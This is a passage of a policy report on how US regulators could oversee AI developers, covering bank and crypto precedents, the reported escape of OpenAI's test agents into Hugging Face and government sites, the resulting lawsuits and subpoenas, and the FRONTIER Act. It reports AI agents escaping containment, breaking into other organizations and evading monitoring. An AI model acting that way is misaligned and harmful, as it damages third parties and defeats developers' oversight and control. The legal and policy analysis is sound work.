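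The OCC gained little from its win in the Second Circuit. The law firm Jones Day, in *OCC Victory in Second Circuit Not a Clear Victory for Fintech Charters* (2021), warned applicants that the states would probably sue again over any charter the OCC granted. A lender would therefore have had to build its business on a charter that a court might later void. Some crypto companies have since chosen a safer option, the trust bank, which holds assets for customers and is specifically mentioned in the law. The OCC conditionally approved five trust bank charters in December 2025.

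An agency that wanted to supervise AI developers could similarly offer a voluntary federal license that protects its holders from state AI laws. Developers might well accept it. States would be the likely challengers, but they might have to wait to sue until the agency issued its first license. Mandatory testing would reach court much sooner, because developers would face its costs at once. In either case, a judge would no longer defer to the agency. Congress had also already given the OCC the power to issue charters that displace state law, an advantage no AI agency has.

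### Crypto and the contest between two agencies

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates stocks, bonds and other investments. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something such as wheat or oil at a later date. Neither agency clearly had authority over Bitcoin, which appeared in 2009, or the thousands of digital tokens that followed it.

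The SEC relied on *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), which involved a Florida company that sold strips of an orange grove along with contracts to tend the trees and share the profits. The Supreme Court held that this was an "investment contract," and therefore a security, because buyers put money into a common enterprise and expected to profit from other people's efforts. Many tokens fit this description, since buyers hope the founders will increase the tokens' value. Bitcoin has no company behind it and looks more like gold, and the CFTC has called it a commodity since 2015. But the CFTC can police only fraud and manipulation in trading of a commodity itself, as opposed to futures on it, and cannot make exchanges for such trading register or keep customers' money separate from their own. If a token was not a security, neither agency could fully supervise the exchanges that traded it.

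The SEC wrote no general rules for tokens and sued companies instead. It sued Ripple in December 2020 over sales of its token, XRP, and the exchanges Binance and Coinbase in June 2023. That July a judge in New York ruled that Ripple had broken the law when it sold XRP directly to institutions, but not when it sold on exchanges to buyers who could not know who the seller was. Less than three weeks later, another judge in the same court refused to draw that distinction in a case about a different company's tokens. The CFTC had described ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, as a commodity in its own lawsuit against Binance, while the SEC's chairman would not say whether it was one.

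Regulating through lawsuits let the SEC begin at once, and many crypto defendants were plainly running frauds, but a change of president could undo the work. After Trump returned to office, the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025 and its case against Binance that May, before any appeals court had decided whether the tokens were securities. Ripple paid $125 million, and its case ended that August with the two trial judges still disagreeing. If the FTC tried to set safety standards for AI developers one lawsuit at a time, those standards would be just as easy to abandon.

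Congress first settled the status of stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. A group of federal regulators asked for a law in November 2021. Six months later the large stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed, and it and a related token lost about $40 billion in value. The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on July 18, 2025, requires issuers to hold a dollar in safe assets for each dollar of tokens. Under the act, stablecoins from approved issuers are neither securities nor commodities, which removes them from the authority of both the SEC and the CFTC. Bank regulators oversee the issuers, and states have a role in supervising smaller ones.

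Regulators have taken many more months to carry out the law. In June 2026 five agencies jointly proposed rules on how stablecoin issuers must verify customers' identities, according to RegReport's *Agencies jointly issue proposal for ‘effective’ customer ID program* (2026). The OCC finished its main rules for issuers on October 21, three months after Congress's deadline. The document runs to more than 700 pages, according to Law360's *OCC Finalizes Stablecoin Rules*. Most of the act takes effect in January 2027, more than five years after regulators asked for it.

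Authority over the rest of the crypto market is still in dispute. Under the CLARITY Act, the CFTC would supervise trading in "digital commodities" and the exchanges that handle it, while the SEC would keep authority over token sales that raise money for a project. The House passed the bill in July 2025, a year after passing an earlier version that died in the Senate. On September 15, 2026, the Senate voted 49–50 on a motion to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes a contested bill normally needs. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) called the result a "stinging defeat." The bill was still pending on October 22, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). It will expire in January, when this Congress ends, unless the Senate passes it first.

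The crypto industry had the president's support, and its main political group had spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. *CLARITY Act Nears Senate Showdown* (Jones, 2026) described years of lobbying and legislative false starts before the vote. The same support helped to pass the GENIUS Act, but stablecoins were an easier subject because they resemble bank deposits. Lawmakers could assign them to bank regulators without creating a new kind of oversight. The CLARITY Act would move power between two agencies overseen by different Senate committees. A law on AI models could involve more committees, including those for commerce, homeland security, banking and defense.

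### How bank examiners could reach an AI developer

Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank hires a contractor for a service the act covers, regulators can examine that work "to the same extent as if such services were being performed" by the bank, according to the American Bankers Association's *Bank Service Company Act*. The covered services include bookkeeping, accounting and statistical work, and regulators have also read the act to cover data processing and mobile banking.

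If a bank pays a developer to run a general-purpose model that scores loan applications, the Bank Service Company Act gives the bank 30 days to notify its regulator. Regulators could then visit the developer and ask how it protects applicants' data, what happens during an outage, and how it warns the bank before changing the model. In 2019 Federal Reserve examiners used this power to inspect an Amazon data center in Virginia that served banks. The act does not require banks to tell vendors about the notice, so many vendors may not know they have been reported, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Fintechs May Be Subject To The Bank Service Company Act* (2021). A developer with hundreds of bank customers may already have been reported without knowing it.

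The power covers the service to the bank and nothing else the developer does. Examiners could ask why the model scored two similar applicants differently, but they would have no clear basis to ask how the developer tests for biological weapons risks or what it will release next month. Several common arrangements also weaken their hold:

- If the bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer performs no service for the bank.
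- If the bank buys software from a company that built it on someone else's model, the developer is a supplier's supplier. Banks want less responsibility for such companies. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) asks regulators to make clear that banks need not manage them directly.
- If the customer is a credit union, its federal regulator cannot examine the developer, because Congress let that agency's temporary power over vendors expire at the end of 2001.

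Regulators have less power to penalize bank vendors than to examine them. The U.S. Code's *Bank Service Company Act* (2014) applies the full set of bank penalties to a "bank service company," which it defines as a company that banks own. Regulators can penalize an outside contractor only in narrower circumstances, such as when it knowingly or recklessly takes part in a violation that harms the bank. Banks are easier to penalize, and Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) notes that regulators have traditionally held them responsible for their vendors. It also describes signs that the OCC might regulate some large vendors more directly.

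The 2024 bankruptcy of Synapse, which connected fintech apps to banks, shows the limits of relying on banks. Synapse's records did not match the banks', and more than 100,000 people lost access to their money for months. Some commentators then urged regulators to use the 1962 act more actively, according to the newsletter Open Banker.

### Guidance that leaves out generative AI

On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will make bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The new version, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), covers methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates," and discusses how banks should test models, including those they buy, before and during use.

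The guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." Banks therefore have detailed advice on checking a conventional statistical formula that scores borrowers, but none written for a language model that does the same job. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage the risks of these tools under the general expectations that apply to everything they do. The agencies say that ignoring the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism, so including generative AI would have had limited effect. They promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of generative AI and agents, but do not appear to have done so by early December.

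On September 11 the agencies also proposed to replace their 2023 guidance on vendors with a looser version. The 2023 guidance expected banks to list all their vendors and watch most closely the ones that support critical activities. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that the new version would drop the category of critical activities and tell examiners to consider a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. A bank could also decide that other factors make up for a vendor's refusal to allow visits or share information. That would suit AI developers, which rarely reveal how they trained their models. The bank would still be liable for a vendor's actions when the vendor performs regulated work. The agencies have extended the comment period to December 16, according to Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators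 Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026).

Bank regulators still have not said how much testing is enough for a loan-screening model. There is a case for this flexibility, since advice written for the chatbots of 2024 would have been a poor guide to the agents of 2026, and small banks struggle with long checklists. The FDIC is also working with trade groups on an independent body that would help certify vendors, so that small banks don't each have to investigate the same ones, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026).

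By June, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were using routine examinations to ask banks to map their use of AI in lending and sanctions checks, according to Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). They also asked about vendors, subcontractors and "kill switches" for shutting systems down. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October regulators wanted to know whether banks used Chinese AI and could control increasingly autonomous systems. State regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of US banks, have gone further by publishing the questions their examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

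Federal examiners may have trouble acting on the answers. In August the OCC and the FDIC raised the standard for formally telling a bank to fix a problem, according to PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators in October to drop such limits because of AI. State attorneys general want Congress to act, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

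### When the bank is a target instead of a customer

On April 7, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of five large banks to brief them on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find software flaws faster than any existing tool, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. The next month, the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cybersecurity examinations of the largest banks to let them strengthen their defenses (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026, *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock*).

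The regulators could do a good deal to help the banks, but the 1962 act gave them no authority over whether Anthropic released the model. The act covers a developer as a supplier to banks, and the danger here came from what other people might do with the model. Anthropic decided on its own to restrict access.

Financial regulators usually work through companies that need a license. A bank can lose its charter, so it has a strong reason to obey an order to stop using a model, and the regulator can give that order without knowing much about how the model works. Most users of a general-purpose model have no license to lose, so such an order might stop a hospital or a bank from using it but would not stop a freelance programmer or a criminal with an ordinary account.

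Even when an AI model's user is licensed, regulatory pressure may not reach the developer. Banks, like small makers of medical devices, often have little bargaining power over vendors, according to the Consumer Bankers Association. The association asks in *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* what happens when a critical AI provider changes its model or has an outage.

The financial disputes were also mostly about which regulator would be in charge. Online lenders still needed state licenses while the OCC and New York argued over charters. Either the SEC or the CFTC could sue a crypto company for fraud during their dispute over tokens, and many states required exchanges to have a license to handle customers' money. AI developers face no comparable licensing requirement.

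## Who could act after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used websites of the SEC and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. The research lab Transluce reported a failed attempt to hack a Department of Education site, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026).

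The Justice Department, Congress, and a few agencies that collect reports or make general rules for business could act. Sector regulators had little to enforce because the agents were not working for a bank, a hospital or a phone company.

### The Justice Department and the problem of intent

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Justice Department can get evidence with grand jury subpoenas and search warrants, and can seek fines and prison terms. The main anti-hacking law it enforces is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it.

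Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that, under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing only after someone had alerted the FBI, according to a Reuters report summarized by Paganini (2026). The late discovery is embarrassing for a company that says it monitors its models, but it would help OpenAI defend itself against a hacking charge.

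Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" if the words "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee." A company is usually responsible for crimes its employees commit as part of their work. But the law attributes an employee's intent to the company, and no court has held that an AI agent has intent.

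Some lawyers think recklessness might be enough. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) cites a part of the CFAA that punishes anyone who "recklessly causes damage" through unauthorized access. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for the test and left them one indirect link to the internet, so a prosecutor could argue that it ignored a known risk. But the same provision also requires the access itself to be intentional, so recklessness about the damage would not be enough if the break-in was accidental.

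They also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program spread across the early internet and crashed computers he had not meant to harm. But Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI was trying to contain its agents, though it did so badly.

A more recent case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, might help prosecutors argue by analogy that OpenAI, rather than its software, accessed Hugging Face's systems. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the court held that when a person uses an AI agent to visit a website, the person is the one accessing it under the CFAA. The government would still have to show that OpenAI meant to access the systems.

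Intent may be easier to prove next time. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who spoke to Johnson, argued that only the first company to have such an incident can say it did not know what its agents might do. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute. Bailey is more convincing about the July break-in, but Kajunju's argument will get stronger if a company repeats a test that has already gone wrong.

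Trump's June 2026 order told the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. A president can change which cases prosecutors pursue but not what they have to prove, so Cohen and colleagues go too far in suggesting that the order exposes AI companies to liability they did not face a few months earlier. As of early December, the Justice Department does not appear to have charged anyone over the break-in.

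Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but Congress barred suits for the negligent design of software, which is roughly the claim a victim of a badly contained agent would want to make. Hugging Face does not seem eager to sue. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### CISA, the SEC and CAISI

In 2022 Congress told CISA to write a rule requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for a final version, and moved its target to May 2026. Companies have no duty to report under the law until a final rule takes effect.

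Even a finished rule would fit this case poorly, because it would require the victim to report the attack. Hugging Face might have to report if it counted as critical infrastructure, which under CISA's proposal would depend partly on its size and partly on what it sells. OpenAI might also have to report, but only because its agents compromised some of its own research systems. It would not have to report that its agents had attacked another company. CISA could subpoena a company that failed to report, but could not fine it or order it to change how it tests models.

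CISA has more power over the federal websites because civilian agencies must follow its directives and already have to report security incidents to it. The Education Department said it had found no sign of an effect on its website or databases. But an agency can report only the incidents it notices, and the company running the agents isn't required to tell the agency about them.

The SEC's main rule on cyber incidents, adopted in 2023, requires a public company to disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The rule did not apply to OpenAI or Hugging Face because both were private companies in July. It would not clearly cover a public company in OpenAI's position either, because it concerns threats to a company's own systems and data. Such a company might have to tell investors about lawsuits that followed the break-in, but that duty is less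 specific and allows more time.

The SEC can still sue a private company that deceives buyers of its shares, so a developer that hid serious incidents while raising money would risk a lawsuit. The SEC does not appear to have acted against OpenAI over the break-in. OpenAI said its agents had read only public information on two SEC websites and had not used SEC credentials or changed any data.

CAISI could have asked OpenAI for the agents' logs and checked the company's account of what went wrong, but only if OpenAI cooperated. It has not published any findings on the incident, though it may still have acted. OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before going public, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and CAISI has largely stopped publishing its research.

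### The FTC and Congress

The FTC did more than any other federal agency, at least in public. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had disclosed that its own models broke into three organizations during testing. The FTC wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). If the companies don't comply, the FTC can ask a court to enforce the subpoenas.

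The FTC would probably have a stronger case for deception than for unfairness, because unfairness requires substantial injury to consumers and the main victim here was another company. If OpenAI promised controls it did not have, the FTC could seek an order requiring it to isolate its tests and let an outside assessor check them. Such an order is the closest any federal agency could come to imposing a binding duty to contain AI agents, but it would apply only to OpenAI.

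Congress can demand answers without alleging that anyone broke the law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on September 9, citing "new, disturbing evidence," according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack By Rogue AI Agents* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that he asked 16 questions. A company may decline to answer a senator's letter, but a committee can then issue a subpoena. Committees cannot fine a company or order it to change its practices, so they contribute mainly by putting facts on the record and writing laws.

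### California and the European Commission

State officials moved faster. By early August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed the company under his state's consumer protection law (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16.

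California is suing OpenAI under laws that are not specific to AI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that the case relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and ignored warning signs. The state also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) adds that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation.

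Bonta can ask for more than the FTC could in a first case. He wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, two defendants would owe about $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But California courts sometimes count far more violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on the number of misleading marketing messages about its pelvic mesh implants. One of the defendants is the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which the FTC might have trouble suing.

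The deception claim is stronger because the state can compare OpenAI's promises with its internal records. The nuisance claim is less certain because OpenAI can argue that the harm was to one company and not to the public. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and had not affected its other customer-facing services. But Bonta argues that the same practices put critical infrastructure at risk, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. A court would have to decide how much risk is enough for a public nuisance when little of the feared damage has happened.

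California also has a law, in force since January 2026, that requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The definition mostly covers incidents in which people die or are injured. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could plausibly argue that the break-in did not qualify, and the reported claims in Bonta's suit do not include a violation of that law.

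The European Commission has the widest formal powers of any body looking into these incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, an October 2026 article in The Next Web. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that formal investigations could begin that month.

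An exemption in the Act may also limit these inquiries. It covers research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this includes the tests in question. If they are right, the European law has a weakness similar to that of the American laws, which mostly apply once a company has customers or victims.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI identified its models as the source on July 21, five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. In August it published a technical report alongside an independent review by METR. OpenAI said it was isolating its tests more thoroughly, restricting the agents' internet access and adding monitoring. It later introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing misbehavior by its models, and it has been notifying organizations whose systems its agents may have affected. Its spokesman told Boone that California was singling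 out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

OpenAI has a point there, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents too. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. That is largely true, and it may explain part of the gap between 27 and 80. The lack of a standard is also the best argument for a legal one, because each developer now decides for itself which incidents to publish. Two of the three organizations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed, and Anthropic found the break-ins only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to check its records.

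### Which duties existed, and which did not

Before July, federal law already prohibited OpenAI from intentionally hacking anyone or misleading its customers about safety, but neither prohibition required it to contain its agents well. A careless developer that made no safety promises would have been in much the same legal position as a careful one until something went wrong.

The September accord and the White House's October demand that companies report and fix such incidents both came after the break-in, and neither carries its own penalty. The government does not appear to have used the Defense Production Act to make the reporting binding.

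No federal body could have required OpenAI to show that its test environment was secure before the test, to stop testing after an earlier warning sign, or to tell a victim by a deadline that OpenAI's agents were responsible. A court could impose some of these duties on OpenAI if a case against the company succeeded, but only Congress could impose them on every developer in advance. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wants to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

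## The FRONTIER Act and rival proposals in Congress

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI identified its own agents as the source of the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. The bill, the most detailed so far for regulating frontier models, would let Commerce officials write binding rules for developers and, in an emergency, order a company to stop developing or releasing a model. Lori Trahan and four other members from both parties cosponsored it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

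The bill is a stricter, standalone version of the frontier-model section of the Great American AI Act, the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. That draft also covered subjects such as workforce training and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill would give developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious incident and require the larger ones to join a public registry, as the online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* explains.

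### Which developers the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company could not stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The bill groups developers into tiers by size, measured over the previous three years and across affiliated companies, and each higher tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

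| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to | Publish a report with each release; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with Commerce |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verification organization for continuing assessments |

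A developer has to pass both financial tests to count as large, so a laboratory that spent billions and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to register. *Congress moves at tech pace* nevertheless predicts that the spending test will expose secretive companies such as Safe Superintelligence, the laboratory OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded.

A more serious flaw is that Commerce could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the law to it.

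### The official in charge and the duties

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint without a Senate vote. The under secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and write the licensing rules for verification organizations. These rules would go through ordinary notice and comment instead of the slower procedure the FTC must follow. Because Congress would expressly delegate these powers, developers would have much less room to challenge the rules than under any current statute.

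A safety framework is a developer's written plan for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

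The developer would have to explain in the framework how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, tests for those abilities, protects the model's weights, and decides whether to release the model or use it internally. It would then have to follow the framework, and an outside auditor would check each year whether it had. Leading developers already publish such frameworks voluntarily, so the main change for them is that violating their own framework would become illegal.

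The bill's incident-reporting rule fits the Hugging Face break-in better than any existing federal rule. It counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but the term should cover agents that escape a test environment and attack another company. OpenAI would have had to report the incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

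Even so, the report would have been confidential, and OpenAI would not have had to tell Hugging Face. The public would learn about incidents only from an annual summary, starting in 2028, that omits company names. The reporting deadline also starts running only when a developer learns the facts. Anthropic discovered its own break-ins when it went back through its records, and the bill does not clearly require developers to look for incidents. The bill also has no rule on containing a model during testing, so Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, proposed adding one. In August he was pushing for a committee vote in September, Kelley reported.

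### Licensed verification organizations

The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body that Commerce licenses after finding it independent of the AI industry. Unlike the yearly auditor, who checks whether a developer kept to its plan, this organization would judge whether the plan is good enough. Its standard would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

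The developer would have to give the organization unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. At least every six months, the organization would send a report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, listing any weaknesses and the corrections it recommends. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it will do about them, and the organization would have seven more to judge whether the response is adequate. Commerce would receive this judgment within 30 days of the original report, and could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

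But no provision clearly requires the developer to make the corrections. The fines apply to a developer that fails to hire an organization, withholds access or misses a report. A developer that responded on time with an inadequate plan would get a negative opinion, which it would have to send to Commerce but not publish. It could then continue unless the danger was imminent.

The start date is also uncertain. The duty to hire a verification organization begins a year after Commerce first licenses one with room for clients, so it would never begin if Commerce licensed none. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the first assessments itself, because no private market for them exists yet, and gradually hand the work over if one develops. That would avoid the delay, but Commerce would need far more technical staff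 than it has. To attract verifiers, the bill shields them from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except in cases of willful misconduct. Developers would hire and pay their own verifiers, which creates a conflict of interest.

### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if he finds that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The government does not now have this power. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but would not need that official's agreement.

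If the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1, the developer has until March 11 to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, by April 10 at the latest. The provisional order lapses on April 15, after 45 days. If the Secretary has issued a final order by then, it lasts 90 days, and he can renew it by making a new written finding each time. A court could not review the provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose more than six weeks of sales before a judge considered whether the danger was real.

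Developers could be fined up to $10 million a day for breaking an order, and people who broke one willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so the company could not copy that model's abilities into a new one.

The bill defines the trigger loosely. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk is itself only a possibility of harm. The Secretary could argue that any possibility that exists today is "present," even if the harm is years away. Developers would reply that "imminent" must limit which risks qualify, and a court would probably agree.

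Section 8 would also protect developers, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over a restriction imposed any other way. In June 2026 the administration got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 without citing any power to require it. If the FRONTIER Act had been law and officials had justified the limits by an imminent catastrophe, OpenAI could have sued, though a company that values its relations with the White House might still comply quietly.

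### Penalties and state law

For most other violations, a developer would face a fine of up to $1 million a day per violation. A single violation lasting a year could therefore cost up to $365 million, which is about a fifth of the annual revenue of a company that barely qualifies as very large, but a much smaller share of the leading developers' revenue.

Commerce could not impose these fines itself. The Attorney General would have to sue, which avoids the jury problem in *Jarkesy* but leaves enforcement to the president's Justice Department. The bill partly offsets this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive developers' reports and sue for the same fines. But a state's case would have to wait if the Justice Department brought its own over the same violations, so an administration friendly to a developer might be able to end the matter with a small settlement.

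In return for these federal duties, Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. Laws in California, New York and Illinois cover much of these areas. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate how people use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on general laws, so it would probably survive.

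The word "new" will cause disputes because it could mean duties that go beyond the federal ones, or only duties that a state creates after the Act passes. The phrase "adopt or enforce" suggests that the bar on state laws covers existing ones, because a state can only enforce a law it has already adopted. A developer sued under an existing state law would argue that the bar applies.

Section 9 would also take effect immediately, while large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. A state framework law could therefore lapse months before a federal duty replaced it. Federal law would never require smaller frontier developers to publish a framework, and states could not require it either.

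### Supporters and critics

Rep. Jay Obernolte presented the bill as a way to keep regulation up to date without slowing innovation or leaving companies with a patchwork of state rules. His Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin stressed that it covers "only the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Some safety advocates also supported it. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside auditing of AI developers, had doubts about the June draft but called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, in a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases. She praised its auditing rules and narrower preemption.

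Preemption of state laws had been the main objection to the June draft. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because of its sweeping preemption. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

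The July bill only partly addresses this objection. It would displace fewer state laws than the June draft, but its preemption has no end date, while the draft's would have ended after three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that this would restrict states permanently. Permanent preemption is riskier for safety advocates because Congress rarely returns to a subject quickly. If the federal duties proved weak, or a future Commerce Secretary ignored them, states could not fill the gap.

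The same group objected that developers would weigh a dangerous model's benefits against its risks themselves and make the first decision about releasing it. This is true, and the main difference between the bill and a licensing system is that the bill never requires developers to wait for the government's approval. The bill's defenders can answer that a licensing office would have to understand each new model well enough to approve it, and that a slow office would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones. The emergency power is meant for the few cases where the developer decides badly. But the Secretary would have to spot those cases in time, and an order would achieve little if the developer had already published the model's weights.

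### Trahan's revisions of November 19

On November 19, Trahan set out revisions that address several of these complaints. A new Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary, would oversee developers. The office could issue corrective orders, and states could keep laws stronger than the federal one.

Corrective orders would fill the largest gap in the July text. An official could require a developer to fix a weakness that a verification organization had found, without first showing that a catastrophe was imminent. Senate confirmation would let senators question the nominee and extract promises before confirmation, but the president could still fire an assistant secretary at will or leave the post to an acting official.

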